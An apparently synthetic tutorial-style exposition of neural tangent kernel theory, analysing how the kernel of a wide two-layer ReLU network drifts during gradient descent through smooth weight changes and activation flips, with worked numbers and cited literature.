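# How the neural tangent kernel changes while a wide two-layer ReLU network is trained by gradient descent

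## The network, its tangent kernel and the infinite-width limit

The neural tangent kernel takes two inputs and measures how much a small training update on one changes a neural network's output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and studied it in networks whose layers grow infinitely wide. In this limit, the kernel converges to a fixed function before training starts and, if the network is smooth enough, stays constant during training. When the kernel is fixed, training is a linear problem with an exact solution. In a network of finite width, the kernel changes during training, so that solution is accurate only to the extent that the change is small. The simplest network that shows this behavior has a single hidden layer of rectified linear units.

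### The network and its training

The network takes an input x, a vector of d numbers, and hands it to m hidden neurons. Neuron r has a weight vector w_r, also of length d, and computes the inner product w_r·x (multiply matching entries, then add). Its output is σ(w_r·x), where σ(z) = max(z, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A neuron is active on x when w_r·x is at least 0; otherwise it contributes nothing. The network then adds up the hidden outputs, each multiplied by an output weight a_r:

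f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x)

The width is m. "Two-layer" counts the two sets of weights, though some papers count only hidden layers and call the same network one-layer. Before training, each entry of w_r is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, written w_r ~ N(0, I), and each a_r is +1 or −1 with equal probability. All inputs have length 1. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) uses exactly this set-up, as does much of the later theory.

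The m terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows like √m. The factor 1/√m therefore keeps the typical size of the initial output the same at every width. For a unit-length input, the initial output has mean 0 and variance 1/2.

The training data are n inputs x_i with targets y_i. The residual e_i = f(x_i) − y_i is the error on example i, and the loss is ½ Σ e_i². Gradient descent takes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight and moves that weight by −η times the derivative, where η is the learning rate. For this network the derivatives are

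∂L/∂w_r = (1/√m) a_r Σ_i e_i 1{w_r·x_i ≥ 0} x_i

∂L/∂a_r = (1/√m) Σ_i e_i σ(w_r·x_i)

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Strictly, the ReLU has no derivative at zero, and these formulas adopt the convention that its slope there is 1. Many proofs, including the main theorem of Du and colleagues, freeze the output weights and train only the w_r.

### The kernel and the speeds of fitting

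Suppose gradient descent takes one small step to reduce the error on x_j alone. Each weight p moves by −η e_j ∂f(x_j)/∂p. To first order, the output on another input x_i then changes by the sum, over all weights, of each weight's movement times ∂f(x_i)/∂p. That change is −η e_j K(x_i, x_j), where K(x_i, x_j) = Σ_p ∂f(x_i)/∂p · ∂f(x_j)/∂p is the neural tangent kernel, the inner product of the two gradients of the output. Summing over hidden and output weights separately splits it in two:

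K(x_i, x_j) = (1/m) Σ_r a_r² x_i·x_j 1{w_r·x_i ≥ 0} 1{w_r·x_j ≥ 0} + (1/m) Σ_r σ(w_r·x_i) σ(w_r·x_j)

The hidden-weight part, on the left, is essentially a count of the neurons active on both inputs. It depends on the w_r only through the activation pattern, the record of which neurons are active on which training inputs. The output-weight part, on the right, varies continuously with the w_r. It is also the whole kernel of the older random features model, in which the hidden weights keep their random initial values. In *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020) identify the hidden-weight part as what training the hidden layer adds to that model.

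The kernel controls training through one short equation. Let the steps become infinitesimally small, an idealisation that goes by the name of gradient flow, so that each weight obeys dp/dt = −Σ_j e_j ∂f(x_j)/∂p. By the chain rule,

de_i/dt = Σ_p ∂f(x_i)/∂p · dp/dt = −Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) e_j

or, with K(t) for the n × n matrix of kernel values on the training inputs at time t,

de/dt = −K(t) e

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) states this as a lemma for squared loss and a general network. The lemma is exact at every width. The only difficulty is K(t), which depends on the weights and therefore on the whole history of training.

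If K did not change, the equation would be easy to solve. An eigenvector of K is a nonzero vector v that satisfies Kv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. K is symmetric, and eᵀKe is the squared length of Σ_i e_i ∇f(x_i), which cannot be negative, so K has n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at least 0. The component of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ would shrink as exp(−λt), independently of the others, so components with larger eigenvalues would be fitted faster. With a finite learning rate η, each step would multiply the component by 1 − ηλ, so it would shrink only if ηλ were below 2.

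Jacot and colleagues checked this on 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They averaged the kernel over the data and found that its three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. They then set a target that differed from the network's initial output only along the second eigenvector, so that a fixed kernel would move the output to the target in a straight line. They trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider ones strayed less from the line and came closer to the predicted exponential. The narrow networks converged faster than predicted, which Jacot and colleagues tentatively attributed to growth of the kernel during training.

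The time needed to fit a dataset therefore depends on which eigenvectors its targets lie along. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved that when the hidden weights of this network are trained from a small initialisation, the loss after k steps at large width is close to ½‖(I − ηK)ᵏ y‖², where K is the infinite-width kernel matrix. On two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR, a dataset of small photographs, true labels lay much more along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues than random labels did. This explains the earlier observation that networks can fit random labels but take longer to do so. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) studied a class of kernels that includes the infinite-width kernels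 of fully connected networks. They found that on real images the eigenvectors are close to polynomials in the principal directions of the data, and that polynomials using directions in which the data vary less have smaller eigenvalues.

### The limiting kernel

At the start of training, each part of the kernel is an average over m independent random neurons. By the law of large numbers, each average approaches its expected value as m grows, which gives the limiting kernel. For unit-length inputs, the limiting kernel depends only on the angle θ between x and x′.

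The hidden-weight part needs the chance that a random neuron is active on both inputs. Only the component of w_r in the plane of the two inputs matters, and that component points in a uniformly random direction. It activates the neuron on x if it lies within 90 degrees of x. The half-planes belonging to x and x′ overlap in a wedge of angle π − θ, so the chance is (π − θ)/(2π). Multiplying by x·x′ = cos θ gives

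hidden-weight part: cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π)

For the output-weight part one averages the product σ(w_r·x) σ(w_r·x′) over the same wedge. The in-plane component has an average squared length of 2, and integrating the product of the two cosines gives

output-weight part: [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/(2π)

*On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) gives both formulas for a network with an extra factor of √2 in front, so its kernel is twice the one here.

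At 60 degrees, cos θ = 1/2 and π − θ = 2π/3. A third of all neurons are active on both inputs, and the hidden-weight part is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The output-weight part is (0.866 + 1.047)/6.283 = 0.304. The kernel is their sum, 0.471. Other angles follow in the same way:

| Angle between inputs | Hidden-weight part | Output-weight part | Limiting kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
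| 60° | 0.167 | 0.304 | 0.471 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 120° | −0.083 | 0.054 | −0.029 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a training set of two inputs at 60 degrees, the limiting kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.471 off it, so its eigenvalues are 1.471 and 0.529. Under a fixed kernel, these are the decay rates of the sum and the difference of the two residuals, which fall to one per cent of their starting values by t ≈ 3.1 and t ≈ 8.7 respectively. Training therefore shifts both outputs in the same direction faster than it separates them, and this gap in speed grows as the inputs approach each other. At one degree the smaller eigenvalue is only about 0.003, and separating the outputs takes about 180 times as long as at 60 degrees.

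The smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix on the training inputs, λ0, sets the slowest rate of fitting, and most convergence proofs require it to be positive. Du and colleagues showed that it is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel, even for the hidden-weight part of the kernel alone. Adding the output-weight part cannot lower it. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) surveys lower bounds on λ0, including one of order δ²/d³ for shallow ReLU networks whose inputs keep a separation δ. This bound may well be pessimistic, but it allows λ0 to be very small when inputs are close together.

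At initialization, the tangent kernel of a finite-width network is close to the limiting kernel but not equal to it. For two inputs at 60 degrees, the hidden-weight entry is half the fraction of neurons active on both. Each neuron is independently active on both with probability 1/3, so the fraction has standard deviation √(2/9)/√m and the entry fluctuates around 1/6 by about 0.24/√m. That is 14 per cent of the entry at m = 100 and 1.4 per cent at m = 10,000, by direct calculation rather than published measurement. The output-weight part is also an average of m independent terms with finite variance, so by the central limit theorem its fluctuations scale as 1/√m too. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) extends the argument heuristically to deeper networks.

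Rigorous bounds took some time to reach that 1/√m rate. Arora and colleagues, in their paper on exact computation, proved that for ReLU networks of any depth, a width of order 1/ε⁴ brings the error down to order ε, which is a rate of m^(−1/4). Terjék (2025), in *MLPs at the EOC*, recovered 1/√m up to logarithms for a family of activations that includes the ReLU and the absolute value, with a better constant for the absolute value. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023), the relative variance of a ReLU network's kernel at a single input grows exponentially in the ratio of depth to width. With one hidden layer that ratio is 1/m, so this growth is negligible when the network is wide.

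### What the 2018 theorems cover

Jacot and colleagues proved two theorems, with different conditions on the activation function. The theorem about initialisation requires only that the activation be Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, as the ReLU's is. The kernel then converges in probability to a deterministic limit as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. They took the widths of successive layers to infinity one after another. Later work removed this restriction, which makes no difference for a network with one hidden layer.

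The theorem about training also requires the activation to be twice differentiable with a bounded second derivative. For any fixed training time T, K(t) then converges to the limiting kernel uniformly over all t up to T as the width goes to infinity, provided the total size of the training signal over that time stays bounded. Squared loss meets this condition because the residual never grows under gradient flow. In this limit, the output obeys the residual equation with a constant K.

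The ReLU has a corner at zero, so it fails the smoothness condition. Jacot and colleagues remarked in a footnote that their smoothness assumptions "do not seem to be strictly needed", and they ran all their experiments with ReLU networks. In one experiment with three hidden layers, they plotted the kernel before training and after 200 steps at learning rate 1, for ten random initialisations. The kernel stayed almost fixed at width 10,000 but visibly "inflated" at width 500. This supported the conjecture that the smoothness assumptions are unnecessary, but did not prove it. *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024) still states the training theorem with the second-derivative condition. For the two-layer ReLU network, Du and colleagues gave a different proof in 2018, with an explicit finite width and no limit on training time.

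The theorem for training also fixes T before sending the width to infinity. It gives no rate, so it cannot be used to predict how far the kernel of a network with a thousand neurons will move.

### The linearised network and lazy training

A constant kernel has an equivalent description in terms of the weights. The linearised network is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its weights around their initial values. Writing Δw_r and Δa_r for the changes since the start,

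f_lin(x) = f_0(x) + (1/√m) Σ_r [ a_r(0) 1{w_r(0)·x ≥ 0} Δw_r·x + Δa_r σ(w_r(0)·x) ]

where f_0 is the initial network. This is linear in the weight changes but still a nonlinear function of x. Its gradients never change, so its kernel stays at K(0) for ever, and its residual under gradient flow is exactly exp(−K(0)t) e(0). If only the hidden weights train, the linearised network is the original network with every neuron's on-or-off state on every input frozen at its initial value. The two can then part company only where a neuron switches.

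Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, for a learning rate below a fixed threshold, the outputs of the trained network and its linearisation stay within order 1/√m of each other throughout training. Their proof requires an activation with a Lipschitz derivative, so it does not cover the ReLU either, although many of their experiments used it. As training time goes to infinity, the linearised network converges to the kernel regression solution, which predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values at the training inputs. If the initial output is zero, its prediction at x is k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y, where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs.

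A wide network can fit its data while its weights barely move, because the small changes add up across neurons. Each weight's derivative has a factor of 1/√m, so one neuron moves by an amount of that order, and its effect on the output has another factor of 1/√m. Each of the m neurons therefore contributes about 1/m, and the total change does not vanish with width. The network can thus change internally even when its kernel stays constant. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, 2025) gives a theorem that the activations of the last hidden layer do not remain constant.

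Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, coined the term lazy training for cases where a model and its linearisation follow nearly the same path until training stops. Any smooth model follows its linearisation for the first few steps, but in lazy training the agreement lasts because the kernel stays close to its initial value. In the opposite case, called rich training or feature learning, the kernel changes by an amount comparable to its own size. Chizat and colleagues traced laziness to the scale of the model's output and treated large width as only one way to produce it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) likewise reports that whether training is lazy or rich at infinite width depends on how initialisation scale, learning rate and width are related.

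### Measuring how far the kernel has moved

Whether a kernel has stayed close to its start depends on the measure. The most common measure is the relative Frobenius distance, ‖K(t) − K(0)‖_F / ‖K(0)‖_F, where the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is a different quantity from the kernel's distance to the infinite-width limit. Lee and colleagues computed the relative Frobenius distance for networks with one hidden ReLU layer on 128 CIFAR-10 images, and for networks with three hidden ReLU layers on 128 MNIST images. In the three-layer networks, the change over 2¹⁷ steps shrank roughly as 1/m, faster than the distance between the initial and limiting kernels, which shrank as 1/√m. So the initial network's kernel predicted training better than the limiting kernel did.

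Proofs of convergence use the operator norm instead, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Changing a symmetric matrix by D moves each eigenvalue by at most the operator norm of D. Du and colleagues showed that at a width of order (n²/λ0²) log(n/δ), the initial kernel is within λ0/4 of its limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The initial kernel's smallest eigenvalue is then at least 3λ0/4. If training moves the kernel by less than another λ0/4, the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ0/2, and by the residual equation the loss decays at least as fast as exp(−λ0 t).

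The Frobenius measure cannot replace this test. For 10,000 nearly orthogonal inputs, the off-diagonal entries of the limiting kernel are about 0.16, and its Frobenius norm is about 1,600. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the average eigenvalue is 1 and the smallest, λ0, is at most 1. A relative Frobenius change of 0.1% is 1.6 in absolute terms, which would be enough to reduce the smallest eigenvalue to zero if it all fell along the slowest direction. This is a worst case, and a much larger change concentrated in the fast directions could do no harm. The operator-norm condition is therefore sufficient for fitting the data but not necessary.

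For predicting what the trained network outputs, neither number is quite the right one. Subtracting the residual equation of the linearised network from that of the real one gives

d(e − e_lin)/dt = −K(0)(e − e_lin) − (K(t) − K(0)) e

The gap between the two grows only through the kernel change acting on the current residual. A large kernel change in directions where the residual is already zero has no effect on the fit, while a small change early in training, when errors are large, can affect it considerably. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) measures the timing of these changes in deep networks by comparing kernels at pairs of times during training. It also measures the distance between the networks' ReLU activation patterns at those times. Both the kernels and the patterns change quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the data) and slowly afterwards. *On the Cone Effect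 in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) uses the kernel's rate of change, called kernel velocity, to separate an early rich phase from what follows.

A measure of feature learning should detect changes in the kernel's shape, not just its scale. If K doubles, its relative Frobenius distance from K(0) is 1, but the only effect is that every direction is fitted twice as fast, as it would be with double the learning rate. An alignment measure, the sum of products of matching entries of K(t) and K(0) divided by the product of their Frobenius norms, stays at 1 under such a doubling and drops only when the relative sizes of the entries change. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) computes both kinds of measure on test inputs. This choice matters for generalisation because the prediction at a new input x depends on the kernel values between x and the training inputs, which the n × n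 training matrix does not contain.

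## What changes the kernel in one step of gradient descent

The kernel is a sum over neurons. Each neuron enters it through its output weight a_r, the size of its activation on each input, and its on-or-off state on each input. A step of gradient descent can change all of these. Write σ_i for σ(w_r·x_i) and 1_i for 1{w_r·x_i ≥ 0}, both of which belong to neuron r. In this shorthand the hidden-weight and output-weight parts of the kernel add up to

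K_ij = (1/m) Σ_r [ a_r² x_i·x_j 1_i 1_j + σ_i σ_j ]

### The three sources of change

When a neuron's output weight a_r changes, its contribution to the hidden-weight part of the kernel changes in proportion to a_r². If a_r goes from 1 to 1.1, the neuron contributes 1.21 times as much as before to every entry K_ij for which it is active on both inputs.

When a hidden weight vector w_r moves, the neuron's activations change size, and the output-weight part of the kernel, Σ_r σ_i σ_j / m, changes with them. Both changes are smooth, and halving the step roughly halves them.

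The remaining source of change is the activation flip, in which a neuron switches on or off on a training input. If neuron r flips on x_i, the hidden-weight part of K_ij jumps by a_r² x_i·x_j / m for every other x_j on which the neuron is active, and K_ii jumps by a_r²/m. The flip does not change entries outside row i and column i. The output-weight part of the kernel and the network's output do not jump, because σ_i is zero at the moment of crossing. The flip therefore affects only how fast the function changes afterwards.

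### The three-input kernel

Suppose for now that no neuron flips. Under gradient flow the output weight a_r changes at the rate −(1/√m) Σ_k e_k σ_k, so a_r² changes at the rate −(2/√m) a_r Σ_k e_k σ_k. If the neuron is active on x_i, its activation there changes at the rate −(1/√m) a_r Σ_k e_k 1_k x_i·x_k. Differentiating K_ij and inserting these rates gives

dK_ij/dt = −Σ_k e_k K3(i,j,k)

K3(i,j,k) = m^(−3/2) Σ_r a_r [ 2 x_i·x_j 1_i 1_j σ_k + x_i·x_k 1_i 1_k σ_j + x_j·x_k 1_j 1_k σ_i ]

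One gradient step of size η changes K_ij by −η Σ_k e_k K3(i,j,k), plus a term in η² that matters only at large learning rates. Here e_k is the residual on example k, and K3 is the three-input kernel, which determines how that residual affects K_ij, much as K determines how it affects an output. In K3, the term with the factor 2 comes from the output weights, and the other two terms come from the activations on x_j and x_i.

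*Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (Huang and Yau, 2019) derives an equation of this form for fully connected networks of any depth. The derivation replaces the factors in the kernel's formula, one at a time, by their rates of change and adds up the results. Applying the same procedure to K3 produces a four-input kernel, and so on without end.

The formula is short for the two-layer ReLU network because most second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights are zero. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) wrote out these derivatives in *Quadratic Models for Understanding Catapult Dynamics of Neural Networks*. Away from the kinks, the only nonzero ones involve a neuron's output weight and one of its own hidden weights.

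### Why the random signs make K3 small

K3 is of order 1/m at the start of training. It is m^(−3/2) times a sum over m neurons, and each term in the sum has a random sign a_r that is independent of everything else in the bracket. The terms therefore mostly cancel, as they do in the initial output, and the sum is of order √m. If all the terms had the same sign, the sum would be of order m and K3 would be of order 1/√m.

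When i = j = k and the input has unit length, all three terms in the bracket contain the same activation and add up to 4σ, so K3 = 4f(x)/m. The initial output has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so K3 is typically about 2.8/m in magnitude. If every output weight had started at +1, K3 would have been about 1.6/√m. At a width of 10,000, these values are 0.00028 and 0.016, which differ by a factor of more than fifty.

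To fit a positive target, gradient descent enlarges the activations of neurons with positive a_r and reduces those of neurons with negative a_r, so the signs and the activations become correlated during training. K3 can stay of order 1/m despite this correlation. The quantity (1/√m) Σ_r a_r 1_i 1_j σ_k is the output the network would produce at x_k using only the neurons active on both x_i and x_j. Each term of K3 is 1/m times such a partial output, multiplied by an inner product of inputs, so K3 is of order 1/m as long as the partial outputs are of order 1.

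The original proof did not need this cancellation. Jacot and colleagues showed that individual weights and activations move at a rate of 1/√m, where m is the width. This is enough to prove that the kernel stays fixed in the infinite-width limit, but it bounds the kernel's rate of change only by 1/√m. Experiments then suggested that the change was closer to 1/m. Huang and Yau proved that rate, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that grows with training time, for activation functions with bounded high-order derivatives.

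*Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) computes the average change in K(x, x) when a ReLU network takes one gradient step from initialisation on a single example x under squared loss. Relative to the kernel, this change is of order 1/width at fixed depth. It grows with the square of the depth, with a further factor exponential in the ratio of depth to width when the two are comparable. For the two-layer network, K3 = 4f/m, so the rate of change is −4(f − y)f/m. At initialisation f has mean 0 and variance 1/2, so the average rate is −2/m whatever the target y. On average, the smooth terms therefore shrink the kernel slightly at the first step.

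### One training example

With a single training example the kernel is one number, λ = K(x, x), and the whole of training reduces to two equations. If the activation patterns stay fixed,

df/dt = −λ e

dλ/dt = −4 e f / m

The output weights and the activations each contribute half of the change in λ. Zhu and colleagues obtained the discrete-step version of these equations for the quadratic model, the second-order Taylor expansion of the network in its weights. For one example, the quadratic model and the network are identical until a neuron flips, because until then f is a sum of products of one output weight and one hidden activation.

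Dividing the second equation by the first removes both the time and the residual, leaving λ dλ = (4/m) f df. Integrating this shows that

λ² − 4f²/m

stays constant throughout training. The kernel therefore depends only on where the output is, not on how it got there. It grows when training pushes the output away from zero and shrinks when training pulls the output towards zero.

Suppose a network starts with f = 0 and λ = 1. Its output is exactly zero if the neurons come in pairs with the same hidden weights and opposite output weights. The value λ = 1 is the average over random initialisations at every width. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) extends this to deeper ReLU networks, whose kernel at a single input has no finite-width correction, unlike that of networks with the smoother GeLU activation. Once the network has fitted the target y, λ equals √(1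 + 4y²/m). At m = 100, a target of 1 raises λ to 1.02, and a target of 10 raises it to 2.24. The increase depends on the size of y relative to √m, so a network of width 10,000 would need a target of 100 to reach 2.24. If a network of width 100 instead starts at f = 1 and learns y = 0, λ falls from 1 to 0.98.

The same result holds for each active neuron. Let s_r = w_r·x be the neuron's activation. Then da_r/dt = −e s_r/√m and ds_r/dt = −e a_r/√m, so a_r + s_r is multiplied by exp(τ) and a_r − s_r by exp(−τ), where τ is the integral of −e/√m over time. Since τ is the same for every active neuron, these neurons differ only in their starting values, and a_r² − s_r² stays constant for each one. With m = 100 and y = 10, τ reaches 0.72.

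In this solution, however, if a neuron has a_r = −1 and starts with a small positive s_r, its s_r would fall to 0 and then become negative, which contradicts the assumption that its pattern is fixed. For τ = 0.72, this happens to every active neuron with a_r = −1 that started with s_r below 0.62.

### Counting the flips

What follows is a direct estimate for the one-example network, not a published result.

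Suppose the output starts below the target. Each active neuron's activation then moves at a speed of |e|/√m, upwards if a_r = +1 and downwards if a_r = −1. With λ close to 1 the residual decays as exp(−t), so its integral over time is |e(0)| and each active neuron moves by about |e(0)|/√m in total. The initial activations w_r·x follow a standard normal distribution, whose density at zero is 0.4. A fraction 0.4 |e(0)|/√m of all neurons therefore starts within reach of zero on the active side. Half of these move downwards, so about

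0.2 |e(0)|/√m

of all neurons switch off. Each of them takes 1/m out of λ, and λ falls by the same number, 0.2 |e(0)|/√m.

At m = 10,000 and |e(0)| = 1, flips lower λ by 0.002 and the smooth terms raise it by 0.0002. The table compares the two effects for a target of 1 and a network that starts at f = 0 and λ = 1.

| Width | Neurons that switch off | Change in λ from flips | Change in λ from smooth terms |
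|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| 10,000 | 20 | −0.002 | +0.0002 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | −0.0002 | +0.000002 |

The number of flips rises with width even though the fraction of neurons that flip falls. At m = 100 the two effects cancel on average, so the increase to 1.02 that the conservation law predicts would not appear. Both effects are also much smaller than the random spread of λ at initialisation, which is about 0.14 at that width.

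For a general target y, the two effects are equal in size at m = 100y². In a narrower network, the smooth terms have the larger effect. With m = 100 and y = 10, solving the neuron equations with switching included and averaging over initialisations gives a final λ of about 2.18, compared with 2.24 without switching. The difference is small even though about 12 per cent of the neurons have switched off by then.

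The random signs do not restore the 1/m rate here, because neurons cross zero only downward. Neurons with one sign drift down through zero, but the neurons with the opposite sign that would drift up through it are inactive. Their gradient is zero, so they do not move to offset the change.

The two movements nearly cancel for a smooth activation whose slope rises from 0 to 1 over a range much wider than the distance a neuron travels, because neurons slightly below zero then also move. Huang and Yau note that their assumptions cover the softplus, a smooth function that can approximate the ReLU arbitrarily closely. This does not extend their 1/m rate to the ReLU, because the constants in their bounds depend on derivatives such as the softplus's second derivative near zero, which grows as the softplus gets sharper. Roughly, the smooth analysis applies as long as the slope rises over a range wider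 than |e(0)|/√m.

There is a related trap in computing the average first update. With probability 1 no neuron sits exactly at zero when training starts, so a time derivative taken at that instant contains no flips for any given network. Yet over a short time η a fraction 0.2 η|e|/√m of the neurons does cross, which is proportional to η as well. Averaging the derivative over initialisations and differentiating the average thus give different answers. A calculation of the first kind gives the −2/m found above and misses the larger term. The rate for the average network is approximately

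dλ/dt ≈ −4 e f / m − 0.2 |e| / √m

with λ close to 1.

### Several examples

An inactive neuron with only one training example can never come back, because nothing moves it. With more examples it can. The activation of neuron r on x_i moves at a rate

d(w_r·x_i)/dt = −(1/√m) a_r Σ_k e_k 1_k x_k·x_i

and the sum runs over every example on which the neuron is active, whether or not x_i is one of them. So if the neuron is active on x_k, and x_k is not perpendicular to x_i, then the error on x_k moves w_r·x_i too, and can carry it up through zero.

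Suppose two inputs are at 60 degrees and both outputs are 1 below their targets. Half of the neurons close to the boundary of x_1 are active on x_2. Neurons with a_r = −1 just above the boundary move down, at a speed of 1.5/√m if they are active on x_2 and 1/√m if they are not. Neurons with a_r = +1 just below it move up at 0.5/√m if they are active on x_2 and otherwise do not move. Multiplying speeds by densities as before shows that, at the start of training, about 0.25/√m of all neurons switch off on x_1 per unit of time and about 0.05/√m switch on. In a network of width 10,000, that is 25 neurons switching off and 5 switching on. The net loss is 0.2/√m, the same as with one example. The change in the kernel's diagonal reflects only this net loss, so it is smaller than the change in the activation pattern.

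Now let the output be too low on x_1 and too high on x_2, again by 1. Consider a neuron with a_r = −1 that is active on x_2 and lies close to the boundary of x_1. Just above the boundary, the two errors together push it down at 0.5/√m. Just below, the error on x_1 no longer acts, and the error on x_2 pushes it up at 0.5/√m. The neuron is therefore stuck at the boundary. Under gradient descent with finite steps, it crosses back and forth, and each crossing changes K_11 by 1/m. Under gradient flow, the formula for the gradient no longer determines the motion there. This is presumably why Du and colleagues remark in a footnote that their differential equation should, strictly speaking, be a differential inclusion, which allows a range of velocities at such points.

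When there are many inputs, the others can affect whether a neuron flips on x_i as much as x_i itself does. Du and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,000 random inputs on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions. Two such inputs typically have an inner product of about 0.03 in absolute value, and a neuron is active on about 500 inputs. If the residuals have random signs, the other inputs together contribute about √500 × 0.03, or 0.7 times a typical residual, to the change in w_r·x_i, while x_i contributes 1 times its own residual.

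The smooth terms also behave differently with several examples. Zhu and colleagues worked out the case of one-dimensional inputs. No neuron can then be active on both a positive and a negative input, so kernel entries between the two groups stay at zero as long as activation patterns are fixed. Within the positive group, K3(i,j,k) reduces to 4 x_i x_j f(x_k)/m. The kernel matrix within each group therefore changes by a single number times the fixed rank-1 matrix with entries x_i x_j. If a neuron's weight crosses zero, the neuron flips off on one group and flips on for the other.

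Inputs in many dimensions that are nearly perpendicular behave quite differently. The term 2 x_i·x_j 1_i 1_j σ_k then affects little besides the diagonal. Treating the patterns on different inputs as independent, every diagonal entry of the hidden-weight part grows at a rate of about

(1/m) Σ_k (y_k − f(x_k)) f(x_k)

The two remaining terms add −(e_i f(x_j) + e_j f(x_i))/(2m) to the off-diagonal entries of the output-weight part, a change that depends on the targets. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, arrived at the same division for random inputs on a sphere with random labels of ±1. They assumed the network is wide enough for all signs of w_r·x_i to stay fixed. In their simulations, the hidden-weight part grew equally in all directions, while the output-weight part grew much faster along the vector of labels. *Understanding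 the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that in a two-layer ReLU network the output-weight part came close to a matrix of rank 2 after only five steps.

Because the last formula sums over k, errors on all n examples raise the same diagonal entry. Integrated over training with targets of ±1, the rate above gives a total rise of about 0.6 n/m. The flips on x_i, by contrast, depend mainly on how far w_r·x_i moves, and for nearly perpendicular inputs that distance does not grow with n unless n is well above the input dimension. On these rough figures, the smooth terms cause most of the change in the diagonal until m exceeds about 9n², which is about 150,000 for 128 training examples. Beyond that width, the flips cause most of the change, and it scales as 1/√m. This may be part of the reason Lee and colleagues, with 128 digits, found that the change scaled as 1/m and not 1/√m.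 The estimate is only a plausible explanation, because their networks were deeper and their inputs were far from perpendicular.

### When only the hidden weights train

When the output weights are frozen at ±1, as in many proofs, the kernel consists only of the hidden-weight part. This part depends only on the activation pattern, so only flips can change it. Du and colleagues based their convergence proof on the fact that the kernel changes little if most activation patterns stay the same during training. Between flips, K is exactly constant and K3 is zero, however far the weights move. A diagonal entry of K can only be 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1.

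In the one-example network this makes the flips more important than before. λ now starts at 1/2 instead of 1, so the residual decays half as fast and each active neuron moves twice as far, about 2|e(0)|/√m. Twice as many neurons switch off, a fraction of about 0.4|e(0)|/√m. At m = 10,000 and |e(0)| = 1, λ falls from 0.5 to about 0.496. For one example, Du and colleagues' upper bound on the kernel's change also scales as 1/√m, so a better analysis could improve only the constants.

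If gradient descent trains only the output weights, neither the activations nor the activation patterns can change, so the kernel is constant at any width.

### Measurements

In the experiment with 1,000 random inputs, Du and colleagues trained for 100 steps on random targets. At each step, they recorded the share of the mn neuron-input pairs whose sign differed from its initial value. This share and the largest distance that any weight vector had travelled both fell as the width grew. This agrees with the estimate that the fraction of flipped signs shrinks with width, but it does not test the exponent.

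*When can we Approximate Wide Contrastive Models with Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) measured the kernel itself in networks with one hidden ReLU layer, trained on a linear loss. The largest change in any kernel entry shrank as width increased, and it varied much more between runs in narrow networks. Networks with the smooth tanh activation behaved similarly. A plot of the largest change mixes flips with smooth change, so it is poorly suited to separating them.

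In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) multiplied the network's output by a factor α, which they varied over many orders of magnitude. The distance the weights have to move to fit the data is roughly proportional to 1/α. With five hidden layers of softplus neurons, the relative change in the kernel followed one power law at small α and fell as 1/α at large α. With ReLU neurons, there was also an intermediate range of α where the change fell only as 1/√α.

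They explain the 1/√α scaling of the kernel's change by changes in the activation patterns. On a finite training set, the outputs are smooth functions of the weights only within patches of weight space, and crossing from one patch to another means that a neuron switches on or off for some training input. If α is large enough, the weights never leave their initial patch, and the ReLU network behaves like a smooth one. At intermediate α, the number of boundaries the weights cross is proportional to 1/α. If the resulting changes in the kernel are uncorrelated, their sum grows as the square root of the number of crossings, so the total change scales as 1/√α.

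In the one-example network the flips are correlated, since each one lowers λ, and their total effect is proportional to their number. This is compatible with the argument of Geiger and colleagues. A flip on x_i changes only row i and column i, so flips on different inputs mostly change different entries of the matrix. In the Frobenius norm, which they used, the squares of such changes add, even if the changes all have the same sign. Their argument therefore applies when flips are few and spread over many inputs. Once many flips have occurred on each input, the consistent decrease in the diagonal entries should begin to show.

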